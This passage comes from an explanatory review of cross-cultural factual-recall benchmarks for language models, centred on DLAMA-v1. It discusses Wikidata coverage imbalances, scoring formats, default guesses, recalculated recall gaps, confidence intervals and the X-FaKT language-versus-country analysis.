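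Neither check establishes that a translated name is the one people use. A fluent question can contain an invented Hindi spelling of a battle's name, and a model that has read about the battle under its usual name may fail to recognise it. GPT-4 was also one of the models Tanwar and colleagues tested, so it may have benefited from names written as it would write them. Translation keeps subjects that DLAMA would discard, but it can make a model that struggles with the wording appear not to know the fact.

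### Adding broader answers

Wikidata's editors record facts at different levels of detail. They list Australia's official language as English but the United States' as American English. They list Paris Hilton's birthplace as New York City but Trump's as the Jamaica Hospital Medical Center, which is in Queens, New York City. A model that answered "New York City" for both would be marked correct only for Hilton.

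The optional fifth step corrects this by adding broader answers. For languages and similar objects, DLAMA follows Wikidata's "subclass of" links (P279), such as the one from American English to English. For places of birth and death, it follows administrative boundaries upward, so Trump's accepted birthplaces become the hospital, Queens, New York City, New York State and the United States. It can't add narrower answers, because a record that someone speaks English doesn't include the dialect.

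This makes some questions much easier. If "United States" counts as a correct birthplace for Trump, a model can answer correctly without recalling anything about New York. KyKim, a Korean BERT model, scored 63.1% on Asian birthplaces and 55.8% on Western ones, and Japan and the United States were among its most frequent answers. Many of its correct answers may therefore have been countries, although the prompt seems intended to elicit a town.

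The fifth step also changes the recall gap, because it doesn't raise both sides equally. Keleg and Magdy published scores with and without it:

| Model and prompt language | Facts | Without broader answers | With broader answers | Recall gap without / with (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, English | Arab / Western | 24.5% / 29.9% | 27.5% / 31.3% | 5.4 / 3.8 |
| arBERT, Arabic | Arab / Western | 26.6% / 19.3% | 33.6% / 23.0% | 7.3 / 10.6 |
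| mBERT, Korean | Asian / Western | 15.0% / 22.6% | 16.4% / 28.5% | 7.6 / 12.1 |

The same set of facts leads to the same conclusion about whether each model does better on Arab or Western facts, but the size of the gap shifts by up to 4.5 points, which is more than BERT-base's whole gap.

### What DLAMA-v1 contains

Keleg and Magdy ran these steps for 20 predicates, keeping at most 1,000 triples per predicate on each side of a pair.

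| Pair | Languages | Non-Western facts | Western facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab-West | Arabic, English | 10,946 | 13,589 | 24,535 |
| Asia-West | Korean, English | 13,479 | 13,588 | 27,067 |
| South America-West | Spanish, English | 13,071 | 13,586 | 26,657 |

In the Arab-West pair, ten predicates reach the limit of 1,000 on both sides, and they supply 91% of the Arab facts. Seven of the ten are about people: citizenship, birthplace, place of death, native language, languages spoken, occupation and musical instrument. Those seven make up 64% of the Arab facts, while capitals contribute only 22 facts, so the total depends much more on recall of biographies than of geography.

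Most of the non-Western facts were new to this kind of test. T-REx contained only 17.92% of the Arab facts, compared with 39.85% of the Western ones, so benchmarks drawn from it could not have included nearly 9,000 of the Arab facts. Some Arab and Western facts may be missing because editors added them to Wikidata after 2018, but that alone wouldn't explain why the Arab share is less than half the Western one.

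Querying Wikidata directly didn't produce equal numbers for every predicate. Four predicates fell well short on the Arab side:

| Predicate | Arab / Western | Asian / Western | South American / Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre (P136) | 452 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Record label (P264) | 166 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 854 / 1,000 |
| Original network (P449) | 127 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
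| Twin city (P190) | 67 / 468 | 387 / 467 | 144 / 465 |

Since the queries were the same for both sides, Keleg and Magdy take the shortfalls as a sign of how much the method depends on what Wikidata holds. The limit of 1,000 hides the full difference, because the table would look the same whether Wikidata had 1,001 usable Western facts about record labels or 50,000. Twin cities are the one predicate here for which neither side reaches the limit, and the Western facts outnumber the Arab ones seven to one. Some of that gap may be real, since European cities have been keen on twinning. Unequal counts also affect the average scores, because they give the two sides different mixtures of easy and hard predicates.

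### How Wikidata and Wikipedia cover the world

Ma and Zhang chose Germany and Vietnam partly because the two countries have populations of similar size. In July 2023, Wikidata listed 290,750 German citizens and 4,744 Vietnamese ones, a ratio of about 61 to 1. The entries for Germans were also fuller, with names in 23 languages and 21 recorded facts on average, compared with 11 languages and 13 facts for the Vietnamese.

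Worldwide figures follow the same pattern. Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021), in *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*, found that 57.1% of the people they counted had a European citizenship, while Europe had 8.8% of the world's population. The Middle East had 2.0% of the people in Wikidata and 5.6% of the population. They give Africa's share as zero only because they looked at the 50 most common citizenships, none of which they classed as African. In August 2026, according to *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of citizenship statements and 14% of the population. The two studies divide the world differently, so they don't show whether the imbalance has shrunk.

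Shaik and colleagues point out that today's population is an imperfect baseline for Wikidata because Wikidata includes the dead. But the imbalance remains when past lives are compared with past populations. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* reports that 77.9% of Wikipedia's biographies of people born between 1100 and 1900 are about people who lived in Europe or North America, which had 18.75% of the world's population in 1820.

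Wikidata's entries on art show a similar difference in depth. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, cites an analysis in which Western artists typically had four times as many recorded facts as non-Western artists, and Western artworks had nine times as many as non-Western artworks.

Wikipedia's coverage of places is uneven too. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia* (2014) mapped articles with geographic coordinates in 44 languages, using data from 2012. Half of these articles were about Western and Central Europe, and 2.6% were about Africa, which had 14% of the world's people. In *African science and tech missing from Wikipedia*, an official of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, puts Africa's share of all articles at around 10% and its share of editors at 2%. The difference between 2.6% and 10%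 is a poor measure of progress because the first figure covers only articles with coordinates.

The Oxford researchers also found that the European articles were slightly shorter than the rest, averaging 419 words against 455. This gives some support to Keleg and Magdy's choice of article length, though an average over all places doesn't show who has the longest biographies.

These imbalances limit any benchmark drawn from Wikidata, even one with the same number of facts on each side, partly because the subjects on one side can be less famous. If a benchmark paired Germany with Vietnam, the top 1,000 people from each would be the best-documented 0.3% of the Germans and 21% of the Vietnamese. A model could then score lower on the Vietnamese facts because many of them were about more obscure people. DLAMA-v1's country sets are larger and the contrast between them is probably milder, but its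 Western side still draws on a much bigger pool.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the research question. DLAMA's selection is suitable for testing whether models recall as much about the thousand best-documented Arabs as about their Western counterparts. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model treats equally famous Arab and Western singers differently has to match the two groups on fame first.

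The other problem is that a benchmark can include only facts that somebody has recorded, which probably makes recall gaps look smaller than they are. Models have probably seen many of these facts in training, because Wikipedia is a common source of training text. Unrecorded facts are likely to be harder for models, and poorly covered countries have more of them. DLAMA's filter for people also requires a citizenship statement, which only 38.26% of the people in the 2026 audit had. Only 2.48% of the birthplaces that the audit could classify were rural, so tests of place of birth include few village births.

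Karmim and colleagues avoid part of this by using the text of Wikipedia articles instead of triples. They started from categories such as "Cultura de Chile", followed the subcategories, and had a sociologist remove irrelevant ones. A classifier trained on 500 hand-labelled articles then helped reduce about 154,000 articles to about 26,000, and a language model wrote a question from each. Their questions cover dishes and slang, for which DLAMA has no predicate. But the questions differ from country to country, so it is harder to tell whether a lower score reflects weaker recall or harder questions. The method also still depends on what Wikipedia covers.

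### Checks for a new set of facts

Someone building a set of this kind can detect most of these problems before testing a model:

- Run each query without the limit of 1,000, and publish the number of facts on each side before and after the language rule. This shows whether a shortage comes from Wikidata itself or from missing names.
- Compare the two sides on article length, page views and number of language editions. If they differ a lot, add a second version with subjects matched on one of these measures.
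- Count the facts per country, and report separately any country that dominates a predicate.
- Look for people who appear on both sides because they have two citizenships, and recalculate the recall gap without them.
- Check how the query handles names that Wikidata stores only once. A ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikidata's developers track their work, describes a shared label with the code "mul" and expresses the hope that editors will delete identical names in separate languages. A query that looks only for Spanish names could then miss a Spanish speaker who has one. For Arabic or Korean, the shared label may be in Latin letters, so it can't simply stand in for a translation.
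- Score how complete the names are on each side. In *SQuIREL* (2026), an entry gets zero for a language in which it has no name. Otherwise, the name counts for 0.6 of the score, the description for 0.3 and alternative names for 0.1.
- Have speakers of each language check a random sample from both sides, including the names and any disputed borders or capitals. Keleg and Magdy considered it infeasible to review all of DLAMA-v1 by hand, but a few hundred triples would give an estimate of the error rate.
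- Calculate the recall gap with and without the broader answers, and save a dated copy of the data, since Wikidata's editors may change the facts the next day.

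## Scoring the answers and telling recall from guessing

Researchers usually score a model by P@1, the share of facts for which its top answer is accepted. If a fact has several accepted answers, any of them counts. Suppose a model gives Cairo as the capital of Egypt, Beirut for Lebanon, Amman for Jordan and Casablanca for Morocco. Its P@1 on these four facts is 75%. It gets no credit for Morocco, even if its second choice was the correct answer, Rabat.

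The same model can get quite different scores depending on how researchers ask the question and check the answer. Some of its correct answers may also be guesses. Either problem can widen a recall gap, hide it or reverse it.

### Four ways to score an answer

| Format | What the model does | What can raise the score | What can lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a closed list | Assigns a probability to every candidate on a fixed list | A short list, or one that excludes tempting wrong answers | Candidates that don't fit the grammar of the template |
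| Multiple choice | Reads the question with a few options and picks one | Elimination, or options that give the answer away | Failure to reply with a valid letter |
| Free answer, text matching | Writes an answer for a program to compare with the accepted names | Long replies that mention several names | Spellings, inflections and synonyms missing from the list |
| Free answer, model grading | Writes an answer for a second model to compare with the accepted one | A lenient grader | A grader that is weak in the language of the answer |

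DLAMA-v1 uses a closed list, as mLAMA did. For each predicate, Keleg and Magdy collect all the distinct answers in a pair, and the model assigns each one a probability of filling the gap. If a name has several tokens, its score is the geometric mean of their probabilities, so that length alone does not lower it. The continent list for the Arab-West pair has only five entries: Africa, Asia, Europe, Insular Oceania and North America. Africa and Asia are both correct for Egypt, so a random pick would be right 40% of the time. Keleg and Magdy acknowledge that models should score higher when choosing from a list than when generating the answer.

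*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) ranks whole sentences instead. The researchers write out "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu" and so on, and check which sentence the model gives the highest probability. This works for both BERT-type and generative models, so researchers can compare the two on the same facts. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) still describes this kind of ranking as avoiding several of LAMA's flaws.

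In multiple choice, a model can rule out some of the options, and sometimes it can pick the right one without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model on the answer options alone. On MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with ten options per question, it chose correctly 41% of the time without seeing the questions, compared with 10% by chance. Weak models may also favour one letter. In *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, one model mostly chose D and another mostly chose C.

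*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on the same news questions with and without answer options. The chatbots could search the web, so this wasn't a test of factual recall, but it gives a good idea of how much the format matters. The chatbots scored 86.9% with options and about 70% to 71% without. The weakest model lost 22 points and the least affected lost 11.

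The format can also change the gap between countries. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, had native speakers write and answer questions about everyday life, such as what snack schoolchildren usually eat. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended the benchmark to more countries and tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in both formats. These are its scores when asked in English:

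| Country | Short answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| France | 67.4% | 97.4% |
| Morocco | 43.4% | 84.9% |
| Australia | 72.0% | 90.3% |
| Bulgaria | 57.0% | 99.2% |

The gap between France and Morocco is 24 points with short answers and 12.5 with multiple choice. Australia is 15 points ahead of Bulgaria with short answers but 9 points behind with multiple choice. The questions in the two formats aren't identical, because the researchers removed multiple-choice questions with more than one correct option. The wrong options may matter more, because they come from other countries' answers, and an American or British answer is probably harder to rule out for Australia than for Bulgaria.

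### Checking free answers

Free-text answers are closer to how people use chatbots, but harder to score. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote a full sentence when Keleg and Magdy told it to give only a name, so they counted a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer. This rule is sometimes too lenient. If the question asks for a neighbour of Algeria, "Nigeria" passes because it contains "Niger". A reply that lists five cities passes if one of them is right.

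Text matching can also be too strict, and more so in some languages than others. Myung and colleagues reduce words to their dictionary forms and remove accents before comparing them. Ousidhoum and colleagues use similar methods, but one team in their contest found that human graders scored its Persian answers 18 points higher than the program did. An error this large in one language could make it look as if there were a large recall gap where none exists.

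A program that scores replies by matching text sometimes measures whether the model followed instructions rather than whether it knew the answer. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) reports that Mistral 7B scored 4.8% on a set of English multiple-choice questions when a program looked for the right option at the start of each reply, and 67.8% when a model judged the replies. About nine in ten replies didn't start with a valid option label. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem in comparisons between languages. On one multilingual exam, accuracy was 19.8 points higher for English questions than for Hindi ones with exact matching, but only 3.8 points higher with a model as judge.

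Model graders work well on short factual answers when they have the correct answer to compare with. Suzgun and colleagues used three, which gave the same verdict on 94.7% of the answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), two graders agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. Long replies are harder to grade. *SimpleQA Verified* had a grader assess each response ten times and found that its verdict kept changing on several kinds of elaborate reply.

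Graders can agree and still be wrong, especially in languages they all handle poorly. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges in 25 languages. The models' verdicts were inconsistent across languages, with an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites very low agreement between model judges and people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

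These results probably overstate the problem for factual recall, because much of this research asks a model to judge quality, which is harder than matching a name to a known answer. Chandak and colleagues tested the difference on mathematics problems. DeepSeek v3's agreement with the true grades was 0.72 when it judged the answers unaided and 0.98 when it could see the reference answer. A grader may still make mistakes with the names of obscure people and villages in different scripts. Speakers of each language should therefore grade a sample from both country sets by hand, to check that the grader's errors aren't mostly in one set.

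Most scoring also gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rewards guessing. P@1 gives the same score to a chatbot that invents a birthplace for an Arab singer and one that declines to answer. The difference matters for a recall gap, and a researcher can report refusals separately. BERT-type models always rank some answer first, so they produce no refusals to count, but they also can't avoid guessing.

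### Entropy and the value of a constant guess

Guessing is easiest when most facts share an answer. Keleg and Magdy measure the variety of answers for each predicate with entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*o*) log *p*(*o*)

Here *p*(*o*) is the share of facts with answer *o*, and the sum runs over the distinct answers. If a fact has several accepted answers, only the most common one counts. The published values match base-2 logarithms. The 22 Arab countries have 22 different capitals, so the entropy for capitals is log₂ 22, or about 4.5. Arabic is an official language of all 22, so the entropy for official language is 0. A program that always answered "Arabic" would score 100% on official language, and BERT-base scored 95.5%.

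Most predicates fall between these extremes. If half the facts have one answer and half another, the entropy is 1 and a constant guess scores 50%. If the split is 90 to 10, the entropy is about 0.47 and the constant guess scores 90%.

This allows a rough check of some DLAMA-v1 scores. For the original language of Western films and other works, the entropy is 0.4, so even allowing for rounding, one answer, presumably English, is correct for at least 90% of the facts. BERT-base scored 88.9%, so a program that always answered "English" would probably have beaten it. For Arab works, the entropy is 0.6, so one answer must be correct for at least 83% of the facts, while the Arabic model arBERT scored 61.2%.

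Entropy measures how varied the answers are, but a recall gap depends more on which answer is most common. For questions about a film's language, that answer is presumably Arabic for Arab films and English for Western ones. The two sets have almost the same entropy, but a program that always answered "English" would score very well on the Western films and badly on the Arab ones, showing a large recall gap even though it had learned nothing about any film.

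Researchers should report a constant-guess baseline beside each score. This is the score a model would get by always giving the one answer that is correct for the most facts on that side of the comparison. They should also score the model's most frequent answer on both sides, to show how much of the gap that answer could produce by itself.

Wiland and colleagues remove the problem by giving each answer to a predicate the same number of facts. They point out that Antarctica is the answer for 72% of the continent facts in T-REx, many of them about tiny islands. Balancing is a sensible way to compare models but awkward for comparing countries. Most Arab singers speak Arabic, so a test with equal numbers of Arabic and Norwegian speakers would no longer represent them. When measuring recall gaps, it is often better to keep the natural mix of answers and report the baseline.

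### What the older models scored on DLAMA-v1

Keleg and Magdy tested BERT-type models, so their results are now of historical interest. They compared the multilingual mBERT with monolingual models trained mainly on English (BERT-base), Arabic (arBERT), Korean (KyKim) and Spanish (BETO).

| Pair | Model and prompt language | Non-Western facts | Western facts | Western lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
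| Arab-West | mBERT, Arabic | 13.7% | 15.1% | 1.4 |
| Arab-West | mBERT, English | 21.2% | 37.7% | 16.5 |
| Arab-West | arBERT, Arabic | 33.6% | 23.0% | −10.6 |
| Arab-West | BERT-base, English | 27.5% | 31.3% | 3.8 |
| Asia-West | mBERT, Korean | 16.4% | 28.5% | 12.1 |
| Asia-West | mBERT, English | 33.0% | 39.9% | 6.9 |
| Asia-West | KyKim, Korean | 22.1% | 19.5% | −2.6 |
| Asia-West | BERT-base, English | 38.3% | 31.9% | −6.4 |
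| South America-West | mBERT, Spanish | 25.4% | 33.8% | 8.4 |
| South America-West | mBERT, English | 27.0% | 37.6% | 10.6 |
| South America-West | BETO, Spanish | 16.0% | 26.5% | 10.5 |
| South America-West | BERT-base, English | 26.9% | 31.3% | 4.4 |

mBERT did better on Western facts in all six tests. arBERT and KyKim did better on facts from their own regions, which Keleg and Magdy take as evidence that monolingual models favour facts close to their culture. BETO doesn't follow the pattern. It scored 10.5 points lower on South American facts than on Western ones. Spain's place on the Western list can't explain this alone, because most of the other Western countries don't speak Spanish.

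BERT-base scored 6.4 points higher on the Asian facts than on the Western ones. This is perhaps the strangest result, since an English model would presumably have been trained on more text about Western people and places than Asian ones.

### Default guesses

The explanation lies mostly in one predicate, country of origin (P495), which covers films, television series and other works. Its English prompt is "[X] was created in [Y]". BERT-base scored 79.7% on the Asian works and 4.3% on the Western ones. A poster by Keleg and Magdy shows that almost all of its correct Asian answers were "Japan", but it also answered "Japan" for 60.2% of the Western works. "Japan" was a default guess that scored well on the Asian set because it is an accepted answer for most of the facts there.

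A model's default guess can also depend on its language. Asked for the original language of a work, arBERT answered "Arabic" for 30.8% of the Western works, and BERT-base answered "English" for 44.6% of the Arab ones. Each model scored higher on works from the culture associated with its language: arBERT was right for 61.2% of the Arab works and 48.5% of the Western ones, while BERT-base was right for 36.1% of the Arab works and 88.9% of the Western ones. A preference for one word could produce much of this difference, even without better knowledge of the familiar culture.

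A model can also guess an answer from a person's name. BERT-base answered "Madrid" for more than half of the South Americans it was asked about, both for place of birth and for place of death. Keleg and Magdy suggest that the model couldn't distinguish South American names from Spanish ones. Guesses from names can also be right, so part of a recall gap may reflect how easily the answers can be guessed from names rather than what the model has learned about the people.

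Other wrong answers fit the region. Keleg and Magdy found that when models were asked which country a place is in or what a person's native language is, their mistakes were usually relevant to the right culture. They call these mistakes educated guesses. P@1 gives a model that puts a Jordanian town in Syria the same zero as one that puts it in Japan, even though the first answer shows some knowledge of the region. A second score for answers in the right region would separate the two, but a model could earn it by guessing from the form of a name alone.

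Comparing two country sets is a good way to expose a default guess, because an answer that suits one set usually fails on the other. But it doesn't show whether any individual answer is a guess. To test that, researchers can remove the subject from the prompt. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) gave BERT-type models prompts such as "___ was born in ___", with no name. For more than half of the predicates, the probabilities for the second gap correlated above 0.6 with those from prompts that included the name, so much of the answer came from the template. GeoMLAMA's scoring includes a related correction.

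In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) combine several tests. They reword each question and treat an answer as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings. They look for clues to the answer in names and templates, and use Wikipedia page views to estimate how likely the model is to have learned the fact. They also put invented people into the prompts. If a model confidently gives the citizenship of someone who doesn't exist, it must be using the name or the template.

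One study examined 1,209 facts that researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, an early generative model, and classified 510 of its correct answers as probably relying on clues that made them easy to guess. The model may still have learned some of those 510 facts, since a fact can be both easy to guess and well known. Using the method across countries would also need care. A Peruvian politician may be famous in Peru but get few page views in English, so a test based on those page views might dismiss a fact that the model had learned from Spanish text.

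Newer models still favour certain answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word examples from 96 categories, such as a vegetable or a gemstone. On average, the top answer in a category made up 63% of responses. In only 14 categories was the top answer also the word most common in general use among those given, so word frequency alone doesn't explain the models' choices. The results suggest that when current models guess on factual questions, many of them will make the same guess. The experiment doesn't show how often they guess, because its prompts have no single correct answer.

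### Recalculating two of the gaps

The DLAMA-v1 totals add up all the facts on each side, so a predicate with 1,000 facts counts about 45 times as much as one with 22. Keleg and Magdy also published each monolingual model's score for every predicate, which allows other ways of calculating the gaps. The following figures are recalculated from their tables and were not reported by them.

BERT-base scored 6.4 points higher on Asian facts than on Western ones, but nearly all of that lead came from the country-of-origin predicate, on which the model tended to answer "Japan". It answered about 5,162 of the 13,479 Asian facts correctly, including 797 on country of origin. Without that predicate, it has 4,365 correct out of 12,479, or 35.0%. The same calculation for the Western facts gives 34.1%, which reduces the lead to about 0.9 points.

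KyKim's smaller lead on the Asian set is just as fragile, dropping from 2.6 points to about 0.3 when native language is excluded. KyKim scored 33.3% on the native languages of people in the Asian set and 2.3% on those in the Western set, and Keleg and Magdy note that it gave "Korean" too often. Its results therefore provide little support for the idea that a monolingual model favours its own region.

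In the Arab-West pair, the four predicates with a shortage of Arab facts distort the totals. Genre, record label, original network and twin city make up about a quarter of the Western total but only 7% of the Arab total. BERT-base scored between 2.8% and 10.8% on the Western facts for these predicates, which pulled down its Western average. Averaging only the ten predicates with 1,000 facts on each side removes this effect:

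| Predicate | Entropy, Arab / West | arBERT, Arab / West | BERT-base, Arab / West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 3.9 / 2.8 | 49.9% / 47.4% | 52.2% / 45.6% |
| Place of birth | 3.9 / 2.6 | 33.7% / 22.3% | 10.1% / 8.8% |
| Place of death | 3.8 / 2.7 | 21.3% / 22.7% | 14.2% / 17.2% |
| Citizenship | 3.8 / 2.4 | 38.1% / 27.9% | 4.1% / 17.5% |
| Native language | 1.0 / 1.7 | 61.8% / 72.8% | 67.7% / 74.4% |
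| Occupation | 2.3 / 2.0 | 3.7% / 3.3% | 4.8% / 14.3% |
| Original language of work | 0.6 / 0.4 | 61.2% / 48.5% | 36.1% / 88.9% |
| Country of origin | 3.1 / 1.3 | 18.6% / 8.7% | 14.7% / 5.5% |
| Musical instrument | 0.9 / 1.1 | 0.3% / 0.2% | 1.9% / 27.7% |
| Languages spoken | 0.8 / 1.5 | 67.4% / 26.1% | 83.4% / 88.7% |
| **Average of these ten** | | **35.6% / 28.0%** | **28.9% / 38.9%** |
| Published total, all 20 | 2.6 / 2.7 | 33.6% / 23.0% | 27.5% / 31.3% |

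With equal weights, BERT-base's Western lead rises from 3.8 points in the published totals to about 9.9, while arBERT's Arab lead falls from 10.6 to about 7.6. BERT-base then appears more biased than arBERT, although the published totals suggest that arBERT is much more biased.

Even these averages depend heavily on single predicates. The original language of works accounts for more than half of BERT-base's 9.9-point gap, and languages spoken account for more than half of arBERT's 7.6-point gap. A model can do well on both predicates by favouring its own language. Still, the direction of each gap is more convincing than its size, because arBERT did better on the Arab side for eight of the ten predicates and BERT-base did better on the Western side for seven.

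Researchers should publish the score for every predicate and give predicates equal weight in the average, so that the result doesn't depend on how many facts Wikidata has for each one. Each predicate should also have a minimum number of both Western and Arab facts. With equal weight for all 20 predicates, BERT-base would show a Western lead of 10.5 points and arBERT an Arab lead of 4.9, but one capital would count as much as about 45 birthplaces.

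### Small samples and the GPT-3.5 pilot

Keleg and Magdy tested only one generative model, GPT-3.5-turbo. In a pilot, they asked it questions in English and Arabic without giving it a list of answers to choose from.

| Predicate | Number of facts, Arab / West | English, Arab / West | Arabic, Arab / West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 22 / 19 | 100% / 89.5% | 63.6% / 89.5% |
| Capital | 22 / 19 | 95.5% / 94.7% | 81.8% / 63.2% |
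| Official language | 22 / 19 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 89.5% |
| Shares border with | 22 / 19 | 95.5% / 89.5% | 100% / 100% |
| Twin city | 67 / 468 | 3.0% / 33.1% | 6.0% / 5.6% |
| Diplomatic relation | 22 / 19 | 50.0% / 84.2% | 63.6% / 68.4% |
| Capital of | 24 / 26 | 100% / 92.3% | 87.5% / 88.5% |

GPT-3.5 did well on basic geography for both sides, but the samples are so small that one Western capital changes the score by more than 5 percentage points. Twin cities is the only large predicate in the pilot, which leaves out all the others, including every one about people. The scores for diplomatic relations are also doubtful. Most countries have relations with many others, so some answers marked wrong may be true but missing from Wikidata.

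A confidence interval gives a better idea of how much such scores could vary by chance. The usual formula for a 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the score and *N* the number of facts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula makes the interval too narrow for small tests, and recommends Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones. For example, in English, GPT-3.5 named the correct continent for all 22 Arab countries. The usual formula gives 100% plus or minus zero, which wrongly implies that another such test would have the same result. The Wilson interval runs from 85% to 100%.

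This method helps show which gaps in the results could easily be chance. When asked in Arabic, GPT-3.5 was right for 18 of the 22 Arab capitals (interval 61% to 93%) and 12 of the 19 Western ones (41% to 81%). The intervals overlap so much that the lead of almost 19 points could easily be chance. The older BERT-base had 8 Arab capitals right (20% to 57%) and 16 Western ones (62% to 94%). That gap is hard to explain by chance, even with so few facts. So is the gap in GPT-3.5's results on twin cities in English, where the intervals are 1% to 10% and 29% to 37%.

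With thousands of facts, chance matters much less than the choice of weights. The interval for BERT-base's published Western lead of 3.8 points is about 1.1 points either way, but equal weights moved the lead by 6 points. The interval assumes that the answers are independent. DLAMA-v1 can include a singer's birthplace, citizenship, native language and instrument as separate facts, and a model trained on little text about her may get all four wrong. Researchers can allow for this by treating all the facts about a person as one unit when they calculate the interval.

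## Telling a missing fact from a language difficulty

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to an Arabic question about where an Egyptian novelist was born. The model may never have learned the fact in any language, in which case the lost accuracy is a knowledge effect. Or it may have learned the fact from English text but failed to recall it from the Arabic question, perhaps because it didn't recognise her name in Arabic script. Accuracy lost by asking about the same fact in another language is a language effect. More text about Egypt might reduce a knowledge effect, while reducing a language effect requires improving the model's Arabic.

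### Crossing countries with languages

To separate the two effects, researchers ask about every country in every language and put the scores in a table. DLAMA-v1 allows a small table of this kind, because each fact has names in both languages of its pair. These are mBERT's scores on the Arab-West pair:

| Prompt language | Arab facts | Western facts | Recall gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.2% | 37.7% | 16.5 |
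| Arabic | 13.7% | 15.1% | 1.4 |
| Loss from English to Arabic (points) | 7.5 | 22.6 | |

The difference across a row is the recall gap between the two country sets in one language, and the difference down a column is the effect of changing the language for the same facts. Switching from English to Arabic lowered mBERT's score by 7.5 points on the Arab facts and 22.6 on the Western ones.

mBERT did so badly in Arabic that its advantage on Western facts over Arab ones nearly disappeared. A small recall gap in a language that a model handles poorly is therefore weak evidence of equal knowledge of both sets of facts.

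The same table can support opposite claims about which effect is larger. mBERT scored 24.0 points lower on Arab facts in Arabic than on Western facts in English. If a researcher changes the country first, the country accounts for 16.5 of those points and the language for 7.5. If the researcher changes the language first, the language accounts for 22.6 and the country for 1.4. Both calculations are correct, so a claim that one effect "dominates" needs to be presented with the full table.

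A third comparison is possible in a larger table, where cells that pair a country with its own language may score higher than the rest of their row and column would suggest. When asked in Arabic, mBERT kept 65% of its English score on Arab facts but only 40% on Western facts. This could mean that Arabic helps a model recall Arab facts, but a default guess such as "Arabic" for someone's native language would produce the same pattern.

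### When every answer is a country

*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) presents a large table of this kind. Its benchmark, often called X-FaKT after its main score, has 802 questions in 13 languages. Each language stands for one country, such as Arabic for Saudi Arabia, Swahili for Kenya and English for the United States. The questions ask which country a city, landmark, festival, artist, athlete or politician belongs to. The researchers translated the question templates with Google Translate, checked them by hand and tested 14 open models.

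All 14 models made fewer mistakes when the prompt language matched the country the fact was about. Llama-3-70B, the best of them, was wrong on 2.36% of the facts in matching languages and 9.85% in the others. For Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, the error rates were 10.0% and 45.8%. Several models correctly identified the artist Rashed Al Shashai as Saudi Arabian when prompted in Arabic but got this wrong in English and Swahili. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that models often store facts separately for each language.

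The comparison is balanced because every country and every language appears once among the 13 matching cells and 12 times among the 156 others. If all cells count equally, neither an obscure country nor a difficult language can create the difference by itself.

Aggarwal and colleagues combine the two error rates into one score. With *a* as the error rate in matching languages and *n* as the error rate in the others, both written as fractions, the formulas are:

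*FRS* = 3/2 × (1 / (*a* + *n* + 1) − 1/3)

*KTS* = 2 × (1 / (|*a* − *n*| + 1) − 1/2)

*X-FAKT* = 2 × *FRS* × *KTS* / (*FRS* + *KTS*)

FRS, the factual recall score, falls as total errors rise. KTS, the knowledge transferability score, falls as the two error rates move apart. Both run from 0 to 1. X-FAKT is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. The harmonic mean is needed because a model that got every question wrong in every language would have a perfect KTS. For Llama-3-70B, the error rates *a* and *n* are 0.0236 and 0.0985. Their sum, 0.1221, gives an FRS of 0.837, and their difference, 0.0749, gives a KTS of 0.861, so X-FAKT is 0.849. The published figures of 0.835, 0.862 and 0.848 differ slightly, probably because of rounding.

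The weak point is that the answer is always a country, so a model could match Llama-3-70B's results without recalling any fact better in one language than in another. Such a model would recall 90.15% of the facts equally well in all 13 languages. When it couldn't recall an answer, it would name the country of the prompt language about three-quarters of the time and otherwise answer wrongly. In languages that don't match the country, that default answer would always be wrong, giving an error rate of 9.85%, but in matching languages it would always be right, which would lower the error rate to about 2.4%.

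A model that always answered with the prompt language's country would score 0 on X-FAKT, because its error rate would be 0% on questions about that country and 100% on the rest. The combined score therefore detects this extreme case, but it can't show how much of a smaller difference between the two error rates comes from guessing. To measure that, researchers could count how often a model's wrong answers in Arabic are "Saudi Arabia", or ask it about invented people.

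Some of the published mistakes clearly come from a language difficulty rather than a missing fact. Llama-3-70B placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but when asked in Hindi it confused the name with Rio de Janeiro and answered Brazil.

### Western languages and Western nations

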